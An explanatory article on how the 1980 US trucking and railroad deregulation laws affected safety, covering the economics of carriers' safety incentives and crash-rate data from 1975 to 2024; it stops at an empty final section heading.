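# Safety effects of US trucking and railroad deregulation in 1980

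## What the Motor Carrier Act and the Staggers Act changed

In 1980 the United States Congress passed two laws that ended much of the federal government's economic regulation of freight transport, meaning its control over prices, routes and who could enter the industry. President Jimmy Carter signed the Motor Carrier Act, which covered trucking, on July 1 and the Staggers Rail Act, which covered railroads, on October 14. Both laws left safety regulation in place, including the rules on equipment, staff and operations meant to prevent accidents. In discussions of these laws, "deregulation" refers only to the economic controls.

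Truck crashes per mile fell after deregulation, and train accidents per mile fell much further. Many people had expected the new competition to make both industries more dangerous, since a carrier (a firm that moves freight for others) can cut spending on brakes, drivers or track when it is short of money. The declines do not settle whether competition is good for safety, because much else changed in those years and the two laws affected the firms they covered in nearly opposite ways.

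### Control by the Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress regulated railroads first, setting up the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to decide whether their prices were "just and reasonable". Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, describes the system that developed. Each railroad had to publish a price list, called a tariff, and charge every shipper (the customer sending the freight) the listed price. It also had to carry freight for anyone willing to pay that price, a duty called the common carrier obligation. In time it became standard practice for railroads to get the ICC's approval before changing any price. They also needed approval to close a line, which could easily take several years, according to *Railroad Regulation* (1990), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

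This was a reasonable way to treat a monopoly, but it worked badly once trucks, barges and pipelines could take the traffic. One reason, according to *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* (Winston, 2005), is that regulated railroads charged more to haul valuable manufactured goods than coal or grain, largely regardless of the cost of the haul. Shippers of manufactured goods could also switch to trucks most easily, and many did. The railroads' share of intercity freight, measured in ton-miles (one ton carried one mile), fell from nearly 70 percent after the Second World War to 37 percent in 1975.

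Congress put interstate trucking under the ICC in 1935, with support from both the railroads and the larger trucking firms (GAO 1991). Existing firms could keep operating, but new ones needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", which was hard to get, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Applicants had to prove that the public required the new service, and existing carriers could block an application by showing that they could provide the service themselves or that their profits might suffer.

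The certificates were very detailed. Carter's 1979 *Trucking Industry Deregulation Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Legislation* gives examples. One firm had to go through Salt Lake City to haul freight between Denver and Albuquerque, which are 442 miles apart by interstate. Another could carry bananas, but could carry pineapples only if it mixed them with bananas. Many certificates did not allow carriers to haul paying freight on the return trip.

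Truckers did not compete much on price either. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to exempt the industry's rate bureaus from the antitrust laws. These were regional associations whose member firms agreed on prices and sent the resulting tariff to the ICC for approval.

Before 1980, regulation covered only part of the trucking industry. Unprocessed farm goods and companies moving their own products were exempt. GAO cites an estimate that about 44 percent of trucking activity was regulated in 1975, compared with all railroad activity. National counts of truck crashes before and after 1980 therefore include many firms that never had regulatory protection to lose.

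### Sheltered truckers and failing railroads

Supporters of trucking deregulation argued that regulated firms were profiting too much at their customers' expense. Carter said the eight largest trucking companies had earned an average return on equity of 28.8 percent the year before, about double what manufacturers earned. The scarce operating certificates had also become valuable. When Associated Transport went bankrupt in 1976, its certificates sold for over $20 million. Carter was arguing for a bill and chose the biggest firms, so his figures are weak evidence about the ordinary trucking company, but the price of the certificates is hard to explain unless buyers expected unusual profits from them.

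The railroads had the reverse problem. In 1970 the Penn Central, a merger of two older companies that made up about a fifth of the industry, went bankrupt. Congress responded in 1973 with a law that moved the Penn Central's system into a new government-owned company, the Consolidated Rail Corporation (Conrail). Other bankruptcies followed in the Midwest. Congress first tried to loosen the rules with the Railroad Revitalization and Regulatory Reform Act of 1976 (the 4R Act). Its declared purpose was to restore the railroads' physical facilities and finances (*Public Law 94-210*, 1976). The act let the ICC exempt some commodities from control, gave railroads more freedom to set prices where they faced competition, and made it easier to close branch lines.

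The railroad industry was still struggling in 1979, when it earned 2.7 percent on its net investment while comparable industries earned more than 10 percent, according to Carter's *Staggers Rail Act of 1980 Statement on Signing S. 1946 Into Law*. Congress expected the railroads to fall $16 billion to $20 billion short of the capital they needed by 1985, and years of postponed track repair had already made the network less safe.

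### The Motor Carrier Act

The *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* shifted much of the burden of proof in entry cases from applicants to objectors. An applicant still had to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" and that its service would meet some public demand or need. The ICC then had to grant the certificate unless objectors proved that the service would harm the public interest. Taking business from an existing carrier no longer counted as harm in itself. The act also gave the ICC 180 days to abolish compulsory detours and required it to set up quick procedures for carriers that wanted to haul more kinds of goods, make stops along their routes, or carry freight on return trips.

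A trucking firm could now raise or lower a rate by about 10 percent a year without the ICC ruling it too high or too low, and the ICC could widen that range. Rate bureaus lost part of their antitrust exemption in stages. From 1984 their members could no longer vote on prices for hauls that a single carrier handled from end to end, though they could still discuss general increases.

Carter had asked for more, including the complete removal of entry and price controls on full truckloads after two years. Mabley and Strack, two former ICC staff members, stressed in their 1982 assessment *Deregulation* that the agency still restricted entry, regulated prices and enforced the duty to serve. They were right about the law as written, but the ICC, under a chairman who favored the change, read it as removing most of trucking from the agency's control. The ICC had also begun to ease entry on its own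 authority in the mid-1970s. Deregulation therefore started before 1980 and went further than the Act required, which makes it hard to use 1980 as a clean dividing line.

The Motor Carrier Act addressed accidents directly by requiring interstate for-hire trucks above 10,000 pounds to carry at least $750,000 of liability coverage, or $5 million for the most dangerous bulk cargoes. The Secretary of Transportation could lower these amounts for two years, but only after finding that doing so would not harm public safety.

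### The Staggers Act

The *Staggers Rail Act of 1980* let a railroad set its own prices unless it had "market dominance", meaning that the shipper had no effective alternative. To keep most rates out of dispute, the law set a threshold based on a haul's variable cost, the part of the cost that rises and falls with traffic. If moving a load added $100 to a railroad's costs, the ICC could not limit a price below $160 in the first year, and that threshold was to rise to between $170 and $180. Above it, the ICC could intervene only where competition was absent. No one could challenge a price as too low if it covered variable cost.

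Railroads also gained a clear right to sign contracts with individual shippers, which ICC policy had prevented from 1962 until 1978. The ICC had at most 60 days to disapprove a contract. If no one opposed the closure of a line, the ICC had to allow it within 75 days of the application, and it had to decide even fully contested cases within 255 days. If a large railroad neglected a lightly used line, the ICC could order it to sell the line to a small operator willing to run it.

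Railroads remained more regulated than trucking. Shippers with no alternative to rail could still challenge high rates, mergers still needed approval, and a railroad had to justify closing a line if anyone objected. When Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995, these powers passed to the new Surface Transportation Board.

The two laws used similar language but had quite different effects. The Motor Carrier Act removed protections that had kept new trucking companies out and prices up. The Staggers Act let railroads respond to losses as other companies do, by changing prices, making deals with good customers and dropping unprofitable services. New rivals had never been the railroads' problem, and no large new railroad entered the industry afterward. Railroads faced more competition than before, but much of it came from cheaper trucking.

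### What happened to prices and profits

Financial pressure on a trucking firm is usually measured by its operating ratio, which is operating expenses divided by operating revenue. A firm at 95 percent keeps five cents of every dollar it takes in, before interest and income tax, and a firm above 100 percent is losing money on its operations. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, a summary of a conference at Northwestern University, report that the average for the 20 largest trucking firms rose from 94.0 percent in 1980 to 96.4 percent in 1985, which cut the margin from 6.0 cents on the dollar to 3.6. Fuel prices fell over the same period and labor costs rose little, so Moses and Savage conclude that the pressure on margins came from revenue. The number of trucking firms had grown by about 19,000 since the Motor Carrier Act, and small carriers with lower costs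 took much of the large firms' full-truckload business.

Truck rates are harder to measure, because almost every firm gave discounts from its published prices. In contract carriage, where a trucker works under a continuing agreement with particular shippers, inflation-adjusted revenue per ton-mile fell by 1.33 percent a year from 1977 to 1980 and by 3.99 percent a year from 1980 to 1984.

Both the law and the economy could have hurt truckers in these years. Mabley and Strack note that intercity truck tonnage fell about 18 percent between 1979 and 1980 and by 1982 was about a third below its 1979 peak, a slump that would have hurt truckers under any rules. Their best evidence for an effect of deregulation is the fall in the value of operating certificates. One firm paid $2.4 million for the right to serve Cincinnati to Atlanta and sold it six years later for $6,000. A temporary recession would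 not make a permanent license nearly worthless. This seems to be convincing evidence that truckers lost protected profits, but it doesn't show how many firms ended up close to bankruptcy, which may matter more for safety.

Railroad prices also fell, by an average of about 22 percent after inflation between 1980 and the end of the decade, but railroad finances improved. GAO found that the Class I railroads, the regulator's largest revenue class, earned an average of 4.9 percent on investment in the 1980s, up from 2.5 percent in the 1970s. Their debt shrank from about 36 percent of capital to 24 percent by 1988. Profits rose despite lower prices because the railroads cut costs by closing or selling lines, shrinking crews and merging. The Cato Institute counts 39 Class I railroads in 1980 and 17 in 1987. Some of the drop in prices came from a shift in traffic toward coal and other bulk freight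 that is cheap to move. Real rail rates had fallen 65 percent by the early 2000s, and Winston cites a survey of the research that attributes at least a third of that drop to the Act.

The word "recovery" can overstate how well the railroads did in the 1980s. Eleven of the 16 Class I railroads that GAO studied earned an average of only 3.5 percent. The trucking firms in GAO's comparison group earned at least 8 percent every year from 1980 to 1988, so trucking was still more profitable than rail even after losing its regulatory protection.

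### Safety rules, safety measures and the fears of 1980

Safety regulation was mostly separate from economic regulation. The 1935 law had given the ICC power over truck drivers' hours and the condition of their equipment as well as over prices, but by 1980 the Department of Transportation was responsible for truck safety rules. One of the department's agencies, the Federal Railroad Administration, wrote and enforced railroad safety rules under a 1970 law. Congress kept both sets of rules in 1980 and later tightened the trucking rules in a series of laws between 1982 and 1999. On the day Carter signed the Motor Carrier Act, Florida dropped all its controls on entry and rates for trucking within the state but kept its safety rules.

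Economic and safety regulation were never completely separate. Judging whether an applicant was "fit" was partly a safety check, and a rule that keeps out new firms also keeps out inexperienced ones, even if safety isn't its purpose.

Studies of the two acts' effects regularly use two measures. The truck crash rate is the number of crashes divided by miles driven. Its trend can depend on whether it counts fatal crashes, injury crashes or all crashes that the police or carriers must report. The rate can also fall while the number of deaths stays level, if trucks are driving more. The train accident rate is the number of collisions, derailments and similar events divided by train miles, counting only those that cause more than a set amount of damage. Before 1975 regulators did not adjust that amount for inflation, so rising repair costs pushed minor accidents into the count and made the early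 trend look worse than it was.

Looking back, Savage writes that every indication pointed to a decline in safety, above all in trucking and aviation. People expected low-cost firms that openly offered less safety, "fly-by-night" operators that would cheat and disappear, beginners who did not understand the risks, and established companies that would cut corners on safety as they neared bankruptcy. Moses and Savage add the worry that price competition would lead to delivery schedules drivers could meet only by speeding and skipping rest. Carter, who supported the trucking bill, told Congress that truck safety was already unsatisfactory and asked for stronger enforcement along with freer competition.

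For railroads, the safety concern was more about the companies' poor finances than about competition, since accidents had increased in the 1960s and 1970s under full economic regulation. Congress put that reasoning into the Staggers Act, which made it national policy to promote a safe rail system "by allowing rail carriers to earn adequate revenues".

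## How competition can lower or raise spending on safety

Under the Staggers Act's reasoning that railroads need adequate revenues to be safe, safety is something a company buys, like fuel or rails, and economists see it the same way. Savage explains that a profit-maximizing carrier chooses its price, level of safety and other service qualities together. A law that changes what the carrier can charge will therefore probably change what it spends on safety too. A trucker who has to match a rival's lower rate has less money for brakes, but may also try to win customers by being more dependable. It isn't possible to tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

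### Paying now to avoid a crash later

New brakes and driver training cost money now, but the crashes they prevent might have happened at any time or not at all. Savage (2013), in *Reflections on the Economics of Transportation Safety*, describes this as a trade of certain costs now against uncertain costs later, which a manager who gives little weight to the future can easily get wrong.

A hypothetical trucking firm can save $100,000 a year by cutting maintenance, but the cut raises the yearly chance of a crash that does $10 million of harm from 1 percent to 3 percent. Average harm rises by $200,000 a year, from $100,000 to $300,000. If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes and has the money to do so, its expected liability rises by more than it saves, so it keeps up its maintenance.

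The firm would learn very little about this from experience. It has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without such a crash if it does proper maintenance, and about a 74 percent chance if it doesn't. Most firms that cut maintenance would still have a clean record after a decade, and neither their customers nor their managers could tell from crashes alone that anything was wrong.

### Firms that cannot pay for a crash

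Now suppose the firm has only $1 million in assets and no insurance. A crash can cost it at most $1 million, and the victims go uncompensated for the other $9 million. The firm cuts maintenance because this still saves $100,000 a year, while a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing $1 million costs it an average of $20,000 a year.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the incentives of such firms in a more general model, where the injurer can choose any level of care. If the injurer is liable for every accident it causes, it takes no care at all when its assets are low enough, and above that point care rises with assets. For a yes-or-no choice like the one in the example, an uninsured firm that cares only about its average profit makes the cut when

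S > Δp × min(A, H)

Here S is the yearly saving, Δp is the increase in the yearly chance of a crash, H is the harm the crash does, and A is the most the firm can lose. min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H. The cut is bad for society whenever S is less than Δp × H. With the numbers above, every firm with less than $5 million to lose makes the cut even though it is bad for society.

A should include everything the owners would lose if the firm closed, including the profits they expect in later years. A small but profitable firm may therefore have a lot at stake. If a firm owes lenders as much as its large fleet is worth, its owners may have almost nothing to lose.

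A firm's incentive to maintain its trucks also depends on the legal rule. Bystanders who sue a carrier generally have to show that it was negligent. If proper maintenance counts as reasonable care, a firm that maintains its trucks owes nothing after a crash, and cutting maintenance raises its chance of losing everything from zero to 3 percent. The break-even point in the example drops from $5 million to about $3.3 million. Shavell found more generally that a negligence rule gives stronger incentives than liability for every accident, but that a firm with few enough assets will ignore either rule.

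Limited assets can also distort which precautions a firm takes. A firm with $1 million in assets is ruined whether a crash does $2 million or $10 million of harm, so it gains from making crashes less likely but not from making them less severe. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* shows that insolvent injurers can overspend on preventing accidents, but not on limiting the damage.

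Research on corporate finance had already reached a related result. *Forced Bankruptcy* (Bulow and Shoven, 1978) modeled how conflicts among shareholders, bondholders and banks determine whether a struggling firm can get the money to continue. *The Effects of Imminent Bankruptcy on Stockholder Risk Preferences and Behavior* (Golbe, 1981) used the conditions from that model to infer what shareholders in such a firm would want. Suppose a firm has $5 million in assets, owes $5 million, and can take a gamble equally likely to gain or lose $2 million. The firm's average gain is zero, but shareholders keep the $2 million if the gamble succeeds and lenders bear the loss if it fails, so even shareholders who dislike risk may want the firm to take it.

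Both papers are about finance, but Savage applies the argument to transport. A carrier close to bankruptcy can save on maintenance and hope to survive until business improves. If a crash happens first, the owners lose little, because the firm would probably have closed anyway.

Owners may not gamble as often as this suggests. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2012), in *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, note that researchers have found little evidence of distressed firms moving into riskier investments. They compared how close firms were to bankruptcy with how close they looked from their accounts, and found that only firms that managed to hide their trouble took on more risk. Creditors who spotted the trouble in time could often prevent the risk-taking. The study covers investment in general, though, and a bank can probably notice a bad investment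 in a factory more easily than a missed brake inspection.

Failing firms may also cut safety spending simply because they run out of cash. A carrier that can't pay both its drivers and its mechanics may put off repairs without considering how bankruptcy would affect its liabilities. Either reason for cutting would lead to more crashes among firms in financial distress, so finding that pattern would not show which one was responsible.

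### Reputation and hidden quality

Customers could punish careless carriers by leaving them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modeled this threat, assuming that no court would enforce promises of quality but that every customer would hear if a firm cheated one of them. Even then, the threat keeps a firm honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good service, the firm has no such profits to lose and will cheat. Customers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality.

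Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the price that keeps a firm honest:

price = c + r × (c − c₀)

Here c is the cost of good service, c₀ is the cost of the worst service a firm can sell, and r is the interest rate over the time customers take to discover poor service. Suppose a careful haul costs $1,000, a careless one costs $900, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. If customers always discover carelessness after a year, the price has to be $1,010. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of discovering it each year, the price in Shapiro's model has to be $1,100. Shapiro cites safety features as something buyers may fail to detect even after the purchase, so reputation probably protects safety less well than it protects punctual delivery.

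The profits that the ICC protected gave truckers something to lose if they neglected safety. Open entry took some of those profits away, so deregulation could weaken the incentive to be safe even at firms nowhere near bankruptcy. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers guard against this by refusing any price that looks too low for honest service, which requires knowing what good service costs. No price is high enough to ensure good service if everyone knows when a firm will close, because the firm has no later sales to protect in its last period. A carrier that expects to fail soon is in much the same position.

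If a new carrier could charge the full price of good service from the start, it could sell bad service for a while and leave before anyone noticed. In Shapiro's model, newcomers therefore have to start at the price of the lowest quality and can charge more only after they build a reputation. Savage (1999), in *The Economics of Commercial Transportation Safety*, thinks poor safety among new carriers is more likely to come from inexperience than from greed. New owners see the bills for equipment and training immediately but may not know what crashes will cost them.

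Shippers can probably judge a carrier's quality better than passengers can. Large shippers often work closely with a few carriers and know them well. Even fairly small shippers send goods every day and settle frequent claims for minor loss and damage, though these claims mainly show how a carrier treats its cargo.

### The people outside the truck or train

Shippers choose and pay the carrier but are hardly ever killed in its accidents. According to Savage, truck crashes killed an average of about 4,900 people a year from 1990 to 1995, of whom about 4,270 were pedestrians or people in other vehicles. Railroad accidents killed about 1,220 people a year over the same period, and all but about 60 of those were people in motor vehicles, trespassers or other pedestrians.

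Even a shipper who knew everything about a carrier's safety would therefore have little financial reason to pay to protect other motorists. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. If carriers don't have to pay for it, their rates are too low, too much freight moves, and each carrier takes too little care. For freight, this looks like a more serious problem than hidden quality, since better-informed customers would do little to solve it.

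More spending by carriers could not have prevented all of these deaths. The chance of a collision between a truck and a car depends on both drivers, and many people killed in collisions with trucks and trains were careless or drunk. Courts in most states divide damages according to the conduct of each side. That gives both sides a reason to be careful, at least if they can pay and are thinking about lawsuits.

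### Why competition can also make carriers safer

A railroad that can set its own prices and drop unprofitable lines has more money to spend on track and more to lose. If the invented firm had more than $5 million at stake instead of $1 million, it would resume maintenance without any change in the safety rules. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, credits partial deregulation with restoring railroads' normal incentives to maintain track and equipment. Higher profits don't guarantee maintenance, however, since managers may still cut it to raise the share price.

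Some customers will pay for better service. Someone shipping delicate machinery cares more about a smooth trip than someone shipping gravel, and Savage expects that after deregulation some carriers would have moved upmarket to avoid price competition at the bottom of the market. Savage also cites a study in which trucking firms that shippers rated highly had costs 6 to 7 percent above those of lower-rated firms, though the ratings covered qualities other than safety. A careful firm may win business even if its customers are poor judges of quality. In the model in Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), high-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and those who stay recommend the firm to others.

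Railroads have less room to compete in this way, because gravel and machinery travel over the same track. There is also little evidence that customers punish carriers for long after a crash. Most of the evidence comes from airlines, where *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) cites research that found little lasting effect on passengers' choices.

### Insurance that prices care, and insurance that doesn't

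The law can require carriers to insure against the harm they might do. Without a requirement, a firm with few assets has little reason to buy full coverage. If a firm worth $1 million insured itself for $10 million, nine-tenths of its premium would cover harm that its victims would otherwise bear.

Suppose the firm must buy the full $10 million of coverage, and the insurer charges the average cost of claims. If the insurer can check maintenance, it will charge $100,000 a year for a well-kept fleet and $300,000 for a neglected one. Cutting maintenance would then save the firm $100,000 but add $200,000 to its premium, so it has the same incentive to maintain its fleet as a firm that can pay for the whole crash.

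If the insurer can't tell the two fleets apart, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, so the cut saves $100,000 and costs the firm nothing. The firm has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because its own $1 million is no longer at risk. An insurer that expects this will charge everyone $300,000. Shavell proved in the general model that compulsory full coverage leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and no care at all if they can't.

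Insurance still has some value when premiums don't depend on how careful a firm is. Victims get paid, and the premium may keep firms out of the market if their business isn't worth the average harm it causes. Savage adds that an inexperienced owner can learn from a large premium what crashes cost.

The amount of coverage also matters. With a $750,000 policy, the basic minimum in the Motor Carrier Act, neglecting maintenance would add only $15,000 to the premium, even if the insurer knew everything about the firm's maintenance. Adding the firm's own expected losses of $20,000 brings the total to $35,000, still far less than the $100,000 the firm would save.

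Truck insurers in the 1990s seem to have set premiums without looking closely at how safely each firm operated. Savage reported in 1999 that insurers put most small trucking firms into a common pool and charged premiums that were only loosely related to each firm's precautions. Savage suspects that insurers relied on government inspectors to find the dangerous carriers, which saved them the cost of doing so themselves.

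The government can also require the maintenance directly. This helps most with firms that have too little to lose for lawsuits to deter them, but only if regulators know what to require and can enforce it. A minimum standard can also help reputation keep firms honest by reducing what they gain from cheating. If the rules raise the cost of the worst possible haul in the earlier example from $900 to $950, a cheating firm saves $50 instead of $100, and the extra payment needed to keep firms honest falls from $100 to $50.

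### The best level of safety is not the highest

Suppose the invented firm already maintains its trucks and could spend another $100,000 a year to lower the chance of a crash from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. This would prevent only $50,000 of harm on average, so on economic grounds the firm should not spend the money, even though people may be hurt as a result. Savage's general rule is that safety is at its best level when the value people place on a little more of it equals what it costs. Beyond that point, society does better to accept some crashes and spend the money on something else.

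A decline in safety after deregulation would not always be a loss. Moses and Savage suggest that regulated airlines may have provided more quality, possibly including safety, than passengers wanted to pay for, and that some passengers might gladly have taken slightly more risk for a much lower fare. This argument is hard to apply. Savage calls it embarrassing that economists cannot say whether transportation has too much safety or too little.

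The argument is also much weaker for trucks than for airlines, because it depends on the person who takes the risk getting the discount. A gravel company that hires a cheap trucker gets a lower rate in return for some risk to its gravel, but people in other vehicles never agreed to the risk they face and gain at most slightly cheaper goods. Savage acknowledges the problem, citing research by psychologists that people tolerate risks others impose on them far less than risks they choose. The public was very angry about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill even though Exxon spent record sums on the cleanup and on settling lawsuits.

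Economists can reasonably reply that H should include the deaths of bystanders, at whatever price people put on avoiding them. This accounts for the size of the harm but not for the bystanders' lack of consent. It also would not change the behavior of the firm with $1 million in assets, which loses the same $1 million whether a court values the harm at $10 million or $50 million. The bystanders' objection therefore seems to be a good argument for safety rules that apply to every carrier, including those with few assets.

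### Predictions for trucks and trains

If the bankruptcy argument is right, carriers losing money should crash more often than similar carriers that are not, and those closest to failure should crash most often. Deregulation reduced the profits of established truckers and raised those of railroads, so by this argument it should have made trucks more dangerous and trains safer.

New trucking firms should have worse safety records than established ones. If inexperience is the main cause, the same firms should improve as they age. If poor records come mostly from owners who plan to cheat and leave, the average for each year's new firms may still improve, but only because the worst ones leave the industry.

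If the investment argument is right, railroads should spend more on track once their finances improve, and accidents caused by bad track should then fall faster than other accidents. Studying a profitable railroad that makes deep cuts would help show whether good finances are enough to keep it safe.

Enforcement complicates all of these tests. Moses and Savage treat safety as the joint result of economic incentives, government surveillance and shared infrastructure such as airports. If deregulation brings in thousands of new firms and the government hires no more inspectors, safety may fall because there are too few inspectors. Conversely, truck crash rates could have fallen even if competition was pushing them up, because Congress tightened the truck safety rules after 1980. Comparing strong and weak firms in the same years, under the same rules, tests the theory better than the national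 trend does.

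## What happened to truck crashes after 1980

Fatal crashes per truck mile fell by about 15 percent in the early 1980s, while freight rates were falling and the number of trucking firms was doubling. If financial pressure makes carriers careless, the rate should have risen in those years. Over the next quarter century, it fell by more than half. Cars also became safer without being deregulated, so to judge the Motor Carrier Act, researchers had to estimate how many crashes trucks would have had without it. They had few years of data and no interstate truckers still under the old rules for comparison.

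### The early record

Trucks had 0.064 fatal crashes per million miles in 1978 and 0.054 in the period from 1983 to 1985, according to Moses and Savage's summary of a June 1987 conference at Northwestern University. Experts from government, industry, unions and universities met there to discuss whether deregulation had made trucking and aviation less safe. R. P. Schweitzer of the Private Truck Council of America, a trade association, supplied the main figures on truck crashes.

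Schweitzer's paper called the supposed danger a myth, so a more neutral source is a useful check on its figures. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), now the federal agency for truck and bus safety, publishes rates for all trucks rated above 10,000 pounds. In FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025), the fatal crash rate falls from 0.0465 per million truck miles in 1980 to 0.0392 in 1985. Both rates are lower than Schweitzer's, perhaps because the two sources count different trucks, but the decline is about the same.

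For less serious accidents, Schweitzer used the reports that interstate carriers had to file with the government. Adjusted for inflation, an index of these accidents per truck mile fell from 100 in 1978 to 69 in 1985.

The adjustment matters because carriers had to report any accident that did at least $2,000 of property damage, and the government kept that threshold fixed for years while prices rose. Inflation therefore added minor accidents to the count, as it did for railroads before 1975. The Department of Transportation recalculated the figures with a threshold that rose with prices, and the decline to 69 comes from that work. The government later raised the actual threshold to $4,400.

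No adjustment can recover accidents that carriers never reported. A firm that wants to look safe to its customers has a reason to leave out minor accidents, and firms that operated within a single state did not have to report nonfatal accidents to the federal government. Underreporting distorts the trend only if the share of accidents reported changes. For example, if carriers reported 80 percent of their accidents in 1978 and 55 percent in 1985, the index would fall to 69 even if accidents were just as frequent.

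Moses and Savage doubt that under-reporting explains the decline, because fatal and nonfatal accidents usually rise and fall together and the count of fatal crashes does not depend on carriers' honesty. This is good evidence that nonfatal accidents fell, but weaker evidence of how much. Fatal crashes fell by only half as much as the index, and the small firms that entered after 1980 may well have been worse at filing federal reports than the large firms whose business they took.

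### Truck miles or car miles

Moses and Savage prefer to measure the danger to motorists by the number of car occupants killed in truck crashes per mile driven by cars. This rate fell by 21 percent from 1978 to 1985, while fatal crashes per truck mile fell by 15 percent.

Whether the crash rate rises or falls can depend on the denominator. Suppose cheaper freight puts 20 percent more truck traffic on the road, while each truck mile becomes 10 percent less likely to involve a fatal crash. The number of fatal crashes then rises by 8 percent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If car travel hasn't changed, the rate per car mile also rises by 8 percent, so motorists face more danger from trucks even though truckers are driving more safely. If car travel has also grown by 20 percent, the rate per car mile falls by 10 percent.

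Moses and Savage argue that car miles are a better measure of motorists' exposure to truck crashes, and that truck miles are more useful to insurers and trucking firms. But truck miles seem better for testing whether carriers cut corners on safety, because more car travel on suburban streets lowers the rate per car mile even if truckers change nothing.

The number of deaths fluctuated more than either rate suggests. According to *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), deaths in truck crashes rose from 4,483 in 1975 to 6,702 in 1979, fell to 5,229 in 1982, and rose again to 5,734 in 1985. Nearly all of the improvement in deaths per truck mile came between 1979 and 1982, when the country went through two recessions, and the rate then hardly changed until 1985. Whether deaths appear to have risen or fallen under deregulation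 therefore depends on whether the count starts in 1982 or 1979.

### The long decline and the rise after 2009

Current federal tables give rates per 100 million miles, so 0.0465 per million miles becomes 4.65. The figures below are from FMCSA. Passenger vehicles are cars and light trucks, such as pickups and vans. Each column shows fatal crashes divided by the miles that type of vehicle drove.

| Year | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles, large trucks | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles, passenger vehicles |
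| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 4.58 | 2.84 |
| 1980 | 4.65 | 2.83 |
| 1985 | 3.92 | 2.11 |
| 1990 | 3.09 | 1.83 |
| 1995 | 2.35 | 1.55 |
| 2000 | 2.23 | 1.36 |
| 2006 | 1.95 | 1.23 |
| 2007 (new mileage method) | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 2009 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2015 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| 2022 | 1.59 | 1.18 |

From 1980 to 2006, truck travel doubled while the number of fatal truck crashes fell from 5,042 to 4,350. The rate of fatal crashes per mile therefore fell by 58 percent, mostly because trucks drove more miles.

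Most of the sharp drop in the fatal crash rate in 2007 came from a change in how the government estimates mileage. The estimate for large trucks jumped by 37 percent that year, while the number of fatal crashes fell by only 3 percent. FMCSA warns that it is misleading to cite truck trends that cross this break, but people still do. For example, *Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation* (Corsi, 2012) gives a 77 percent fall in the fatal crash rate from 1975 to 2009. Without the change from 2006 to 2007, the fall is still about 68 percent.

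Deaths in truck crashes fell to 3,380 in 2009, the fewest since the federal count began in 1975, then rose 58 percent to 5,340 in 2024. Truck miles grew by only 14 percent over the same period.

Some of this increase also comes from reclassifying vehicles. In 2016 the government began classifying trucks more accurately by weight, which moved 329 vehicles in that year's fatal crashes from the light pickup category to large trucks. The number of large trucks in fatal crashes rose by 488 that year, so the change could account for about two-thirds of the rise.

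Comparisons are more reliable between years that share a definition. Deaths per truck mile rose by about 25 percent from 2009 to 2015. They peaked in 2021 and 2022, but in 2024 they were nearly identical to the 2016 level. Fatal crashes fell again in 2024, but according to the National Safety Council's *Large Trucks*, 120,724 large trucks were in crashes that injured someone, 5.4 percent more than in 2023.

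Trucks did worse than other traffic after 2009. Deaths per mile in passenger vehicle crashes barely changed between 2009 and 2015. Part of the reason may be that 2009 was a deep recession year with unusually few truck crashes. Deregulation is an unlikely cause, since it was almost thirty years old by 2009.

### Trucks compared with other traffic

Savage attributes much of the long decline to changes that helped everyone on the road, such as better vehicles, better emergency care, wider use of seat belts and less drunk driving. The table supports this, because the rate for passenger vehicles was flat from 1975 to 1980 and then dropped, as the truck rate did. The timing of the improvement in trucking is therefore weak evidence that the Motor Carrier Act caused it.

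Savage also concludes that the fatal crash rate fell faster for large trucks than for all vehicles, which is true by a small margin. From 1980 to 2002, the number of large trucks in fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 57 percent, compared with 51 percent for all vehicles. From 1980 to 2000, the declines were almost equal.

Fatal crashes per mile fell by 16 percent for trucks and 25 percent for passenger vehicles between 1980 and 1985, when financial pressure from the new competition should have been most severe. If the truck rate had fallen as much as the passenger vehicle rate, there would have been about 560 fewer fatal truck crashes in 1985. By 1995 trucks had caught up, with a decline of 49 percent since 1980 compared with 45 percent for passenger vehicles.

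The early gap is probably the best evidence in the national figures that deregulation did some harm, but a decline in drunk driving may explain much of it, since that would have reduced deaths far more among passenger vehicle drivers than among truck drivers. According to IIHS, 51 percent of the passenger vehicle drivers who died in crashes in 1982 had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 percent, compared with 17 percent of the truck drivers who died. By 1985 the share among passenger vehicle drivers had fallen to 43 percent, and the number who died with a level below 0.08 percent had increased.

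Combination trucks, which are mostly tractors pulling trailers, carry most long-distance freight, so the ICC's rules mattered more to them than to single-unit trucks, which do mostly local work. How the two kinds' safety records compare depends on the starting year. Between 1975 and 1985 the fatal crash rate fell by about 18 percent for both. Between 1980 and 1985 it fell by 8 percent for combination trucks and 36 percent for single-unit trucks, which looks bad for deregulation, but the single-unit rate was much higher in 1980 than it had been in 1975.

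The national figures are hard to reconcile with a large and lasting increase in truck crashes. Deregulation may still have had a smaller harmful effect in the early 1980s, which tougher safety rules and enforcement could have offset later.

### Estimates of what deregulation caused

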